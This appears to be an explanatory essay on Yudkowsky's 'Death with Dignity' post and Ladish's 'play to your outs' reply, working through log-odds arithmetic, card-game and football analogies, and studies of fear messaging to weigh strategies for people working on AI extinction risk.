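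The phrase "death with dignity" usually means something else, and readers who know only the ordinary meaning are likely to misunderstand Yudkowsky. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill adults who ask for them. A patient who refuses resuscitation makes a related choice, giving up some chance of a longer life to die in the way she prefers. Dignity in this sense can be a reason to accept a lower chance of survival. Yudkowsky uses the word only as a measure of the chance of survival, so for him dignity can never be a reason to accept a lower one.

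### What was a joke and what was policy

The post's title added to the confusion by presenting death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy. At the end of the post, an imaginary questioner asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, or rather that it previews what he might have to say if things got that desperate. When the questioner asks which to believe, Yudkowsky advises working out what is true. He wanted to leave an easy way out for readers who might otherwise panic.

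Bensinger later wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. According to him, only the title and that last answer were jokes. The title was funny because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of motivating oneself is a strategy. The figure of 0% was loose language, but the pessimism was sincere, and so was the suggestion that others who shared it should adopt the same attitude. Bensinger also went through several things that readers might take the post to mean:

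| Possible reading of the post | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders think success very unlikely and make decisions accordingly | True of a plurality, weighted by their influence on decisions |
| Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5% | False |
| Researchers at MIRI must think in terms of dignity | False |
| MIRI has given up on reducing existential risk from AI | False |
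| MIRI will stay pessimistic even if the situation improves | False |

His evidence about the research team came from a survey he had run a year earlier. He had asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The question set no time limit and covered more than extinction. Five MIRI researchers gave answers of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people can't represent a whole team, but three of them thought a good outcome at least 30% likely. At 30%, one more bit raises the chance to 46%, so these three had little need for a goal designed for people who see no hope.

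MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic for years. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares gave humanity a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, but later fell again. By 2022 he and Yudkowsky were even gloomier and less sure what to do. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky wrote the post partly because both men had come to think that candid conversation would improve humanity's chances.

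### Problems with counting in log odds

Log odds and probability of survival always rise together, so for a single choice it makes no difference which one someone maximizes. The two aims can conflict when someone averages log odds over several possibilities. One LessWrong reader compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between 0.1% and 1%. The coin toss gives 0.55% overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should prefer it. But in log odds, the two results of the toss are −9.96 and −6.63 bits, which average −8.30, while a certain 0.5% is −7.64 bits. Someone who maximized average log odds would therefore refuse the coin toss, even though accepting it would save an expected 4 million more of the people now alive.

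Someone trying to maximize humanity's expected log odds of survival would have a reason not to learn the truth. Suppose humanity's chance is 0.55% because some undiscovered fact makes it either 0.1% or 1%, each equally likely. Finding out which doesn't change the overall chance of survival, but it lowers the expected log odds from −7.50 to −8.30 bits. This is awkward because Yudkowsky recommends the goal to people who want to face reality.

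Yudkowsky replied that dignity is a guide for the short term, and that in the long term people should aim to raise the probability of survival itself. He compared this to gambling. Betting all your money on a 51% chance of doubling it has a positive expected return, but after ten such bets in a row you would have only about a 0.1% chance of having anything left. A gambler who expects more opportunities should stake only part of the money each time. Similarly, people in a nearly hopeless position can improve their odds by small factors while they wait for something better.

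The comparison assumes that more opportunities of this kind will come, and that nobody will get the chance to greatly raise the probability of survival at once. If a treaty could raise that probability from 1% to 30% in one step, passing it up for steady progress would be a mistake. Yudkowsky accepts this limit and recommends pursuing dignity only until humanity is out of the lowest part of the curve.

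Another reader pointed out that doubling the odds counts as one bit whatever the starting odds, so measuring progress in log odds gives no extra weight to work that helps if the pessimists are wrong. The earlier researcher, for example, was 90% sure of her model, which gave a 0.1% chance of survival, and she put the chance at 30% if the model was wrong. One project would double the odds of survival if her model is right, and another would double them if it is wrong. Weighted by her confidence in each case, the first project gains nine times as many bits as the second. But it raises her overall estimate of survival only from 3.09% to 3.18%, while the second raises it to 4.7%.

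The researcher can solve all of these problems simply by combining the possibilities into one overall probability of survival before converting it to log odds. Choosing plans by dignity then never favors one that lowers humanity's chances. It also never leads to a choice that the probability alone would not, so the argument for using dignity has to be psychological or practical.

One practical argument for using bits is that people with very different forecasts may find it easier to agree on them. An optimist and a pessimist might both think that a project would double the odds of survival, even if they expect it to add very different amounts of probability. But they will agree on the bits only if they agree on how the project helps, and an optimist who thinks alignment is easy may consider it unnecessary.

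### Does the name invite people to give up?

Many readers objected to the post's attitude rather than its mathematics. The commenter AI_WAIFU wrote that aiming to help humanity die with dignity amounts emotionally to giving up, whatever the odds, and expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a future worth living in. AI_WAIFU also warned that the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism", a gloom that leads to no work.

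Jeffrey Ladish makes a narrower objection in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He assumes for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize its log odds of survival. He disputes only that "dying with dignity" is the right mindset for doing so. He finds it demotivating and depressing, although he recognizes that others may not. If he is right about himself, adopting this mindset would reduce his contribution to humanity's survival, which would make it undignified by Yudkowsky's own definition.

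*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, a review of essays on living with a high p(doom), agrees with Yudkowsky. It suggests that few people can think success very unlikely and still be motivated by hoping for it. Those who believe they can may instead be aiming to act as well as they can, which is much the same as aiming for dignity.

Another reader suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, which would make it less gloomy without changing its use of log odds. The new wording would probably have offended fewer people, but someone who wants to be a hero may be drawn to dramatic schemes with little chance of success, which Yudkowsky was trying to discourage.

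The comments on the post support both sides. One reader had concluded, from this post and another report, that the experts had no workable plan, and decided to try to solve alignment. Another was reorganizing their life for similar reasons. But a third said the post had brought them to tears, and a fourth said they were going drinking. We can't tell from the comments which reaction was more common, since people who despaired may have been less likely to comment. The reader who decided to work on alignment seems to have been reacting to the lack of a plan, and might have done the same if Yudkowsky had never mentioned dignity.

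### Dignified plans and plans that work

The alignment researcher Alex Turner criticized the proposal in an essay subtitled "Against Motivation Via Dignity Points". He imagined his mother trapped in a vault and objected that looking for dignified plans is different from looking for plans that would get her out. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* replies that the two searches differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans.

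The reply is correct by Yudkowsky's definition, because a plan with no chance of freeing her earns no dignity. But people rarely calculate log odds before they act. They go by what feels dignified, and most of Yudkowsky's own examples are honourable failures. Warning the managers improves humanity's chances only if they might listen, but a reader could easily conclude that the warning counts in itself. Yudkowsky objects to such gestures, and in the same post he criticizes people who pick easy problems for an illusion of progress. Still, Turner is right that a plan that merely looks respectable may satisfy someone who wants to behave well, though someone who wants to free his mother will reject it.

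The review of essays also describes a case in which the two aims coincided. When its author's wife had cancer, the author did many things to avoid regretting, if she died, that they had missed something that might have helped. She recovered. Fear of regret worked well there because it kept the author focused on what might save her. It may work less well as a motive for preventing extinction, since nobody would be left to feel regret.

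### Whether the new goal is self-deception

A person who replaces a goal she can't reach with an easier one, and then feels successful, may be fooling herself. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* defends Yudkowsky against this kind of worry by comparing the alternatives for someone who cares about survival but expects to fail. She may end up doing nothing. She could try to stop feeling discouraged by long odds, but few people manage this. She could persuade herself that success is likely. Or she could change her goal from survival to raising the log odds of survival.

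The defence of working for dignity is that changing a goal does less damage than changing a belief, because each belief affects many others. A researcher who talks herself into believing her method will probably work may also start to misjudge how much time is left and which critics deserve an answer. If she changes only her goal, she can still believe what the evidence supports, and most actions that served the old goal will also serve the new one.

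The argument is good, but the post weakens it by comparing the change of goal to "trying to try". Yudkowsky had used this phrase in a 2008 essay to criticize people who aim to convince themselves that they have made an effort and therefore stop too soon. Turner's complaint is similar. Pursuing dignity avoids this problem only for people who remember that the points stand for a chance of survival.

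People working for dignity may also deceive themselves about how many points they have earned. Johannes Mayer, who has written about being at peace with doom, compares the proposal to video games that nobody can win, in which players measure how long they survive. But he notes that players can see their progress, while nobody can see humanity's log odds of survival. Yudkowsky says people can actually obtain dignity, but they may never know whether they did. A researcher could spend ten years on a project she considers dignified while it helps AI companies build dangerous systems sooner.

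Someone who adopts dignity as a goal can still say honestly that humanity will probably die and that this would be terrible. *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* says that living in a doomed world doesn't change a person's values, even if it calls for a different strategy. On this view, dignity is a way of pursuing survival when survival is unlikely, and people should drop it if it starts to lead them away from survival.

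### Judging by feel, and choosing a frame

Yudkowsky's main practical defence of dignity is that asking whether an action is dignified gives the same answer as carefully calculating its expected value, but faster. The calculation has to include second-order effects such as lost trust. Many people forget these effects when they try to be rigorous but notice them at once when they think about dignity.

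No one can say whether a meeting with a government minister would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.10% to 0.11%. It is easier to judge that a civilization that warns its governments is handling the danger better than one that doesn't. The review of essays also says that many useful steps, such as talking to governments or learning to interpret neural networks better, are not complete plans for survival. Someone who looks only for complete plans might overlook them.

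People may judge dignity more reliably than tiny changes in the probability of survival, but nobody seems to have tested this. Their sense of dignity may also mislead them in predictable ways. For example, negotiating with a brutal government might do more for survival than writing an eloquent open letter, yet feel much less dignified.

Bensinger doubted that one attitude could suit everyone. He liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply, and thought they guard against different mistakes. Yudkowsky worried about people losing touch with reality, and AI_WAIFU about people losing motivation. Bensinger advised trying several attitudes and keeping whichever works, since people know their own minds best. *dying with whimsy* describes one person's solution, a mixture of playfulness and sober assessment, and argues that people who can work well whatever they think of the odds are the most likely to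 succeed.

*MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* recommends trying Yudkowsky's attitude for an hour or two and expects people who find it harmful to stop using it. This is sensible advice for private use, but an hour is only long enough to find out whether a thought is unpleasant, not whether a year of thinking that way leads to more or better work. People who become demoralized may not be able to stop when they choose. A well-known researcher who publishes his attitude to thousands of readers also can't adapt it to each of them, so it matters how gloomy messages affect people on average.

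### Experiments on gloomy messages

Yudkowsky defended plain speaking against the worry that it would drive some people to despair. He had tried for a while not to alarm anyone, and it had not helped much. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger, even at the risk of panic. This is partly a claim about how people respond to bad news, which psychologists have studied for other dangers.

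*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, reports the largest experiment on climate messages. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a control group or to one of 11 short exercises, one of which was reading about the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do a tedious on-screen task that paid for real trees to be planted.

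The gloomy message increased information sharing by 12.1%, more than any of the other 10 exercises. The largest increases in beliefs and policy support came from other exercises, and were only 2.3% and 2.6%. None of the 11 led people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer. Most of the benefits were among people who were not already sceptical about climate change.

If AI risk is similar, a gloomy post may spread widely without producing much work. But the comparison is unreliable for several reasons. Participants who had just finished an exercise may have had less patience for a boring task, whatever the exercise was about. They were also members of the public who spent a few minutes on a message, while many of Yudkowsky's readers had followed the subject for years and some could make it their career. Most importantly, the gloomy message described severe harm but included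 no claim that efforts to prevent it would almost certainly fail.

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a review of research on frightening messages, bears more directly on this last difference. Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues combined results from 127 articles, many of them about health, with 27,372 participants in total. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They worked better when they included advice on what people could do about the danger, and when people had to act only once rather than repeatedly. The reviewers found no conditions in which such messages backfired.

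This gives some support to both Yudkowsky and his critics. Fear alone does not seem to paralyse people, which counts against the worry that any alarming forecast will make them give up. But his forecast offers almost no assurance that action will help, and alignment research takes years of repeated effort. Both conditions make fear less likely to motivate people. The idea of dignity could be seen as an attempt to make up for the missing assurance by giving people something they can do even if they can't expect to save the world. These studies don't show whether it succeeds, because they tested advice that would reduce the danger, not a substitute for reducing it.

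Research on messages about AI has mostly measured opinions. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in which 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe reported more concern about catastrophic risks but no less concern about present harms, which worried participants more throughout. The experiments did not measure whether anyone later wrote to a politician, gave money or changed jobs.

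Researchers could test Yudkowsky's proposal better by giving the same bleak forecast to people who already take AI risk seriously, presenting it to some in terms of dignity and to others in terms of winning. They would then record what people in each group do over the following months. Until someone does this, writers with a bleak forecast have better evidence for adding a concrete task that readers can carry out than for making the forecast sound darker or more hopeful.

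## Playing to one's outs without assuming what is convenient

In 2006 the English player Craig Jones reached the semifinals of a professional tournament in Honolulu for Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which two people use creatures and spells to reduce each other's life total to zero. Jones was losing the fifth and last game against Olivier Ruel. According to Snyder's *Char To The Face*, Ruel had seven life and had destroyed Jones's creatures. Jones had three life and one useful card, Char, which deals four damage to a creature or a player.

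Jones could kill one of Ruel's creatures, as the commentator Mike Flores thought he should, or damage Ruel himself. He chose Ruel, who fell to three life. The next card from Jones's shuffled deck was Lightning Helix, which deals three damage, and he won the match. According to MTG Wiki's *Craig Jones*, people call this draw the "Topdeck of the Century". Players use "topdeck" to mean drawing the right card just when you need it.

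The draw was lucky, but it would have been useless if Jones had killed the creature. Suppose four of the 40 cards left in his deck could each deal three damage. With Ruel on three life, Jones would have had a one in ten chance of winning on the next draw. With Ruel on seven, he would have needed three such cards before Ruel won. Jones told Snyder that killing the creature would only have delayed Ruel's victory by a turn. Levy makes a similar point in *Pro Perspective*, where he says that the winners of this match and another famous one had both put themselves in a position where the right card would win.

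### When playing for one card costs nothing

Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, uses the match to teach a general strategy. Playing to your outs means assuming, when you choose your moves, that one of the cards or events that could still save you will come. Suppose a player can be saved only by End Hostilities, a card that sweeps the creatures off the table. If she expects to draw it, she should keep a creature in her hand, where it will be safe, and protect her life total. There are four possible results:

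| | The card doesn't come | The card comes |
|---|---|---|
| She plays normally | She loses | She probably loses |
| She plays for the card | She loses | She probably wins |

Playing for the card does not reduce her chance of winning, because without that card she loses whatever she does. This is true whether her deck contains four copies or only one.

The strategy is a mistake when the position isn't lost. In *From The Lab*, Jones describes making this mistake in Philadelphia, a year before Honolulu and also against Ruel. He had a solid position and could have let the match run out of time, after which Ruel might have conceded. Instead, he tried for a win that depended on drawing the only copy of one card in his deck, and ended up about to lose. Similarly, in events where players had to build their decks on the spot, he kept trying for spectacular combinations when a sound, ordinary deck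 would have been enough.

People remember Honolulu better than Philadelphia, which may make long shots look more successful than they are. StarCityGames points out that a single amazing draw decides matches less often than players tend to think.

### Ladish's proposal

Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* after a friend mentioned the Magic strategy in a discussion of Yudkowsky's post. Ladish writes that a player who is far enough behind should look for some way to win, however unlikely, and prepare for it. Losing players are often tempted to limit the damage and take small gains instead, but this almost always fails when they are that far behind.

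Ladish considers playing to one's outs the same strategy as working for dignity, with a different attitude. He has in mind a careful, alert player who knows she will probably lose but keeps trying to win until the game is over. He also leaves more room for hope than Yudkowsky does. Thinking about a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning, and he sees no conflict between that and accepting that the odds are bad.

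A Magic player knows which cards are in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive advanced AI. Playing to one's outs may therefore mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Ladish suggests searching for alignment methods that might work, for exceptionally talented researchers, and for policies that would gain time or weaken the race to build AI. When commenters pressed him, he said he knew of no outs and was working on things that outs might require.

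One commenter's example of an out was an accident in which an AI system does enough damage to make headlines before anyone builds a more dangerous one. This might give people a slim chance to rein in research. A lawyer could play to this out by drafting legislation now, so that it is ready if politicians want it. If the accident never happens, or politicians ignore it, she will have lost a few months' work.

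### Working on what any success would need

Ladish expects that any plan for survival will need several things to go right. He thinks it is legitimate to pick one of them and work on it, even if the others will probably not happen in time.

Suppose survival requires a reliable alignment method, enough time to apply it, and companies willing to use it. A researcher puts the chance of finding the method at 10%. If someone finds it, she thinks there is a 20% chance of enough time, and if there is enough time, a 30% chance that the companies will cooperate. The chance of survival is then

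0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%

If her work raises the chance of finding the method from 10% to 20%, the chance of survival doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%. She still considers it unlikely that there will be time and unlikely that the companies will cooperate, so her work adds only 0.6 percentage points. If she had assumed both, she would have calculated a gain of 10 percentage points.

This is a good defence of work on one part of a plan, but people can disagree about which parts every plan must include. An alignment method is essential if companies will soon build superintelligence, but much less urgent if governments stop them for 50 years. A researcher who says her speciality is necessary for survival may only mean that it is necessary for the plan she has in mind.

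### "If my scheme can't work, we are dead anyway"

Yudkowsky and Ladish both reject an argument that is easy to confuse with playing to one's outs. It goes like this:

1. Humanity will survive only if a certain unlikely assumption is true.
2. If the assumption is false, everyone will die whatever I do.
3. So my choices matter only if the assumption is true.
4. So I should act as if it is true.

Someone might assume that a clever scheme will work, or that superintelligence is still 30 years away. This report calls such a claim a convenient assumption, and Ladish calls it a "comfortable improbability".

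The conclusion does follow if the second premise is exactly true and nothing matters except survival. But the premise is usually only approximately true, and the difference can reverse the answer. For an assumption A, a scheme changes the chance of survival by

P(A) × (gain if A is true) − P(not A) × (loss if A is false)

Suppose A has a 2% chance of being true and, if it is true, the scheme raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If A is false, humanity has a 1% chance without the scheme, and the scheme halves it by using up money and goodwill. The expected gain is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, and the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 points. The scheme therefore makes survival less likely overall. Its inventor overlooked this because she rounded 1% down to zero when she said everyone was dead anyway.

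The argument is valid in the narrow case where the scheme changes nothing of value if the assumption is false. The player waiting for End Hostilities is in that position, and the lawyer with her draft legislation very nearly is. Both can act on the assumption without believing that the lucky event will happen, because their choice makes little or no difference if it doesn't.

Survival is also not all that matters. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that in many games the worst win is better than the best defeat, which may not be true in life. A drastic measure might be worth a lot of suffering if it improves humanity's chances by 2 percentage points, but perhaps not if it improves them by 0.02. Someone who looks only for the best available out may never ask whether it is good enough to justify the harm it does. Even if a scheme can't lower the chance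 of survival, people still have to live with its other effects, perhaps for decades.

### How quickly assumptions multiply

Yudkowsky's most practical objection is that people don't stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. Five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, leave

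0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024, or 0.24%

Someone who has made these assumptions is planning for a situation that has about a 1 in 400 chance of being real. She may not realize it, because a 30% chance never seemed hopeless and she didn't count how many such assumptions she was making.

The figure would be higher if the assumptions tended to be true together. For example, if alignment turns out to be easy, today's methods may also work on stronger systems, and companies may be able to afford to use them. If the first assumption has a 30% chance of being true and each of the other four has an 80% chance given those before it, the chance that all five are true is about 12%. The objection therefore doesn't rule out every plan that rests on five assumptions, but it is a good reason to write them down and ask how likely each is if the earlier ones hold.

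Yudkowsky adds that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once. A commenter on Ladish's post remembered a softer version, that you can do this "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea, but was slightly confused about why.

A limit of one assumption makes little sense as a rule about probability, because two assumptions that each have a 50% chance are together far more likely to be true than a single assumption with a 1% chance. But there are two better reasons for something like it. Someone who risks everything on one bet has nothing left for a second, and someone who has already made one assumption tends to misjudge the next. Suppose a researcher has built her plans on an assumption with a 10% chance, and then finds that they also need a second one with a 10% chance. The plan now has a 1% chance of resting on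 true assumptions, so she should compare it with every other plan she could switch to, including ones she rejected when she thought the figure was 10%. Instead, she may think she has to make the second assumption because her plan fails without it.

### Preparing for one surprise or for many

Yudkowsky also objects that convenient assumptions leave people badly prepared for the lucky surprises he thinks survival depends on. He thinks such surprises happen, but almost never the particular one somebody is counting on.

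The arithmetic partly supports him. If there are ten possible surprises, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. But people can usually prepare better for a specific surprise than for surprises in general. Suppose specific preparation gives humanity a 50% chance of making good use of one surprise if it happens. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of survival. General readiness that gives a 10% chance of using any of the ten adds nearly one point, so it is better. If general readiness gives only a 3% chance, it adds about 0.3 points, and specific preparation is better.

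So the answer depends on how much general readiness helps when the surprise arrives, and Yudkowsky's only evidence about that is his own judgement. The card players don't settle the question either. Jones won in Honolulu by preparing for one kind of card, but he told Snyder something close to Yudkowsky's view, that the main benefit of hard work is to leave a player better placed when luck goes her way.

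This objection applies to counting on one surprise, not to preparing for it. A lawyer who drafts legislation for use after an accident can still believe that the accident probably won't happen, and can change her plans when she learns something new. Someone who takes the accident for granted will find that harder.

### Schemes that look better than they are

Yudkowsky thinks untested plans for AI are much less likely to work than they seem. If a plan looked certain to work in theory, even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice. If it looked 40% likely to work, he would give it 0%.

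The scheme that looks most promising is likely to disappoint, for a statistical reason. Suppose someone considers 100 schemes, each with a real 2% chance of success, and her estimates contain random errors. She will choose the scheme whose chances she has overestimated most, because it looks best to her. That error is likely to be larger the more schemes she considers and the less she knows about each.

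Yudkowsky's exact figures are harder to defend. Nobody has tested them, and a rule that turns every 40% estimate into 0% would make it impossible to choose between a fairly promising plan and a silly one. The discount should also apply to plans that seem sober, such as a treaty or a better method of interpreting neural networks.

Still, overestimating the odds does the most damage when a scheme can do harm. In the earlier example, the scheme gained 20 percentage points if the assumption was true. If the actual gain were only 5 points, the expected gain would fall from 0.4 points to 0.1, while the expected loss would still be 0.49. A harmless scheme whose odds were overestimated would just be less useful than its inventor hoped.

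### Taking resources from better work

Yudkowsky also objects that desperate schemes usually do harm. He thinks the people who invent them tend to answer every criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. Even when a scheme causes no direct damage, it takes people and money away from work that might have prepared humanity for a lucky break.

Long shots differ in how much they take from other work. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposed offering the world's best mathematicians, scientists and engineers the salaries of top athletes and film stars to spend a year on alignment. The attempt might well fail, but if new donors paid for it, existing projects would lose little except the time their researchers spent advising the newcomers. Someone who spends her own evenings on an odd idea takes even less from others. But if the money for the proposal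 came from a fund that already supports alignment research, the proposal would have to be better than the projects it replaced.

A field with a few hundred researchers can also pursue some long shots if each is small and the people working on it know it is unlikely to succeed. The main danger is a scheme whose supporters demand most of the available resources because, they say, nothing else can work. They would need strong evidence for that claim, and they avoid having to provide it by assuming what is convenient.

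### Nobody has the full list

Several readers thought that, despite Ladish's warnings, playing to one's outs would lead people into the same mistakes. The commenter Joe Collman argued that the comparison with Magic fails because players know their outs and humanity doesn't. Something that looks like an out may not be one. People may also have thought of only a small fraction of the outs that exist, and someone who pursues those may destroy others without noticing.

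For example, suppose a campaigner decides that an international treaty is humanity's only hope, and publicly attacks everyone who works at an AI company to win support for it. A few years later, the best chance of survival turns out to be a group of employees willing to report that their company's newest system is dangerous. Because of her attacks, they no longer trust anyone in her movement enough to approach them. She never consciously assumed that there were no other outs, but as Collman pointed out, a person can make this mistake just by failing to ask whether there are any.

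Ladish agreed that finding outs is very hard, but didn't think Yudkowsky's approach made it easier. He thought people without a path to victory would probably lose whichever name they gave their strategy, and he expected that in most futures where humanity survives, somebody had found an out and played to it. He thought the greater danger was that too few people would look for good plans. A leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

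Collman replied that it is much easier to make a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If one reckless plan does ten times as much harm as one good plan does good, Ladish's slogan has to lead to more than ten good plans for every reckless one to do more good than harm. Collman expected the post to help most readers, but worried that the harm done by only a few of the others would outweigh that benefit. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, though he thought people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

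The objection is strong against irreversible acts, such as using up public trust on a single plan. It gives little reason not to work on a known out, because nobody can prepare for possibilities nobody has imagined. Levy makes a similar point about threats when he says that a player who is too careful about cards she doesn't even know about will probably lose more games than one who plays straightforwardly.

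### A hundred players with one hand of cards

A Magic player makes all the decisions for her side. Another commenter imagined 100 people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to do many unrelated things that often worked against each other. One group might join the most careful AI company to help it stay ahead of its rivals, while another campaigns to slow that company down. Either plan might improve humanity's chances if everyone followed it, but the two may mostly cancel out if half the people follow each.

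Ladish answered other points in the same comment, but not this one. The best answer may be to separate looking for outs from acting on them. A hundred people searching independently will probably find more outs than a hundred following the same leader, and their disagreements do no harm. Acting on an out can affect everyone else, so anyone about to act should check what others are trying and whether her plan would ruin theirs. Working for dignity doesn't solve this problem either, since two groups with conflicting plans can both think their plans are dignified.

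A reader who liked Ladish's post suggested adopting Yudkowsky's attitude first, to guard against self-deception and unethical schemes, and then playing to one's outs in daily work. Ladish was not very confident that playing to one's outs would suit people in general.

### When a losing side should gamble

Playing to one's outs often means accepting a worse average result for a better chance of winning. Suppose an American football team is 30 points behind with eight minutes left. A touchdown is worth six points and usually one or two more, so the team needs at least four. Its opponents will gladly allow short passes, which gain about ten yards each and feel like progress but use up the clock. With short passes, the team will score one more touchdown, or two with luck. Long passes are its only real chance, even though they usually fail and a run of failures may leave it even further behind.

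Suppose a team that is behind will lose by an average of 20 points if it throws short passes, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and by an average of 28 points if it throws long ones, with a standard deviation of 14. If the results follow a bell curve, the team will win about 0.6% of the time with short passes and 2.3% with long ones. Long passes make its average result worse but nearly quadruple its chance of winning. A team that is ahead should throw short passes. If it expects to win by 10 points with short passes and by 2 with long ones, with the same standard deviations as before, switching to long passes would lower its chance of winning from 89% to 56%.

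Coaches often gamble too little, perhaps because losing by 14 after steady progress looks better than losing by 30 after a string of failed passes. People working on AI risk may feel a similar pressure to choose projects whose failure would look respectable. But coaches also have good reasons for caution in an ordinary game, since they want to avoid injuries and save their trick plays for a game they can win. These reasons matter much less if humanity is about to die out, because there would be no later efforts to save resources for.

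The logistic success curve shows the same pattern. Below a 50% chance of survival, the curve gets steeper as the odds improve, so a gain in log odds adds more probability than an equal loss takes away. Above 50%, the reverse is true. The table shows a gamble that either multiplies the odds of survival by four (adding two bits) or divides them by four (removing two bits).

| Survival before | If the gamble succeeds | If it fails | Average if both are equally likely | Chance of success needed to break even |
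|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 21% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 16.7% | 26% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 74% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 97.9% | 79% |

At 1%, the gamble is worth taking if it succeeds just over one time in five, but at 90% it has to succeed about three times in four. People with different forecasts can therefore agree about what a gamble would do and still disagree about whether to take it. A football team that gambles risks only its own match, but a pessimist who gambles with AI also exposes the optimists to the risk.

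A gamble also needs a real chance of making things better, and disorder alone may not provide one. Wizards of the Coast advises losing players who can't see their outs to keep the game complicated, partly because this gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake. But in a difficult engineering project, most unplanned changes make failure more likely, so someone who disrupts AI development at random should expect to lower the chance of success, even if it is already only 1%.

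Finally, a team can see the score, but nobody knows humanity's true chance of survival. One of Ladish's commenters noted that even in fairly simple games, one of your outs may be that the next few turns won't be as devastating as you think. In that case, ordinary good play will usually beat almost any attempt to play for a particular out.

Suppose a pessimist is 80% sure that humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and thinks it is 90% if she is wrong. Her overall estimate is 18.8%. The gamble would lower this to 18.3%, even though the table seems to favour gambling at 18.8%. This is because the gamble changes whichever chance is the real one, raising it from 1% to 2.1% if she is right and lowering it from 90% to 83.3% if she is wrong. She would have to be more than 86% sure of the 1% figure before an even gamble of this kind improved humanity's chances.

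## Which scenarios deserve the effort

A forecaster who thinks humanity's chance of survival is probably 1%, but may be 90%, has two very different futures to prepare for. If alignment is nearly impossible with present methods, she might look for a new theory of how AI systems learn. If present methods are good enough, such a theory would add little, and she would help more by making sure every company uses those methods.

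People often use "world" to mean one way the facts could turn out, and they tend to choose which worlds to work on by one of three rules. Some choose the worlds where humanity will most likely survive, so that their efforts fit the future they hope for. Others choose the worlds where it will most likely die, because the danger is there. A third rule is to choose the worlds where effort changes the outcome most, which may not be either of these groups.

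### Where the survival is and where the gain is

To find where effort changes most, multiply the probability of each world by what the effort would achieve in it, and add the results:

expected gain = sum over all worlds of P(world) × gain in survival in that world

In the example below, alignment may be easy, medium or hard. The gain in each world is how many percentage points one unit of effort, such as a large research programme, adds to the chance of survival.

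| World | Probability | Survival | Share of all survival | Share of all failure | Gain per unit of effort | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% | 70% | 3% | 1 point | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 29% | 30% | 5 points | 75% |
| Hard | 40% | 1% | 1% | 67% | 0.5 points | 10% |

The overall chance of survival is about 41%. Easy worlds account for 70% of that chance, but humanity would very probably survive in them without help. Hard worlds account for 67% of the chance of failure, but effort achieves little there. Medium worlds account for smaller shares of both, yet they provide 1.5 of the 2.0 percentage points that the programme is expected to add to the chance of survival.

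A much gloomier forecaster might accept all the survival rates and gains but put the probabilities at 2% for easy worlds, 8% for medium and 90% for hard. Her overall chance of survival is then 6%. The programme's total gain falls from 2.0 points to 0.87, of which hard worlds contribute 0.45, medium worlds 0.40 and easy worlds 0.02. Because hard worlds now contribute slightly more than medium ones, the programme should aim at them instead.

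That lead is too small to rely on. If she moved one percentage point of probability from hard worlds to medium ones, medium worlds would lead again. The lead also depends on a generous estimate of what effort can do in hard worlds. Raising survival from 1% to 1.5% multiplies the odds by about 1.5, while raising it from 40% to 45% multiplies them by only 1.2. If the programme improved the odds by the same factor of 1.2 in both, it would add about 0.2 points in hard worlds, and medium worlds would be worth twice as much to her. Someone who wants to work on hard worlds needs a reason to think that progress is unusually easy there, for instance because hardly anyone has tried.

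Weighting worlds by how much effort can change their outcomes is different from assuming for convenience that one of them is real. If the gloomy forecaster assumed she was in a medium world, she would credit her programme with 5 points instead of 0.4.

### Worlds where trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who want to reduce the risk from AI should focus mostly on worlds where the usual way of engineering fails. Engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. If this works for AI, he thinks, humanity will probably survive, so the worlds where AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this method fails.

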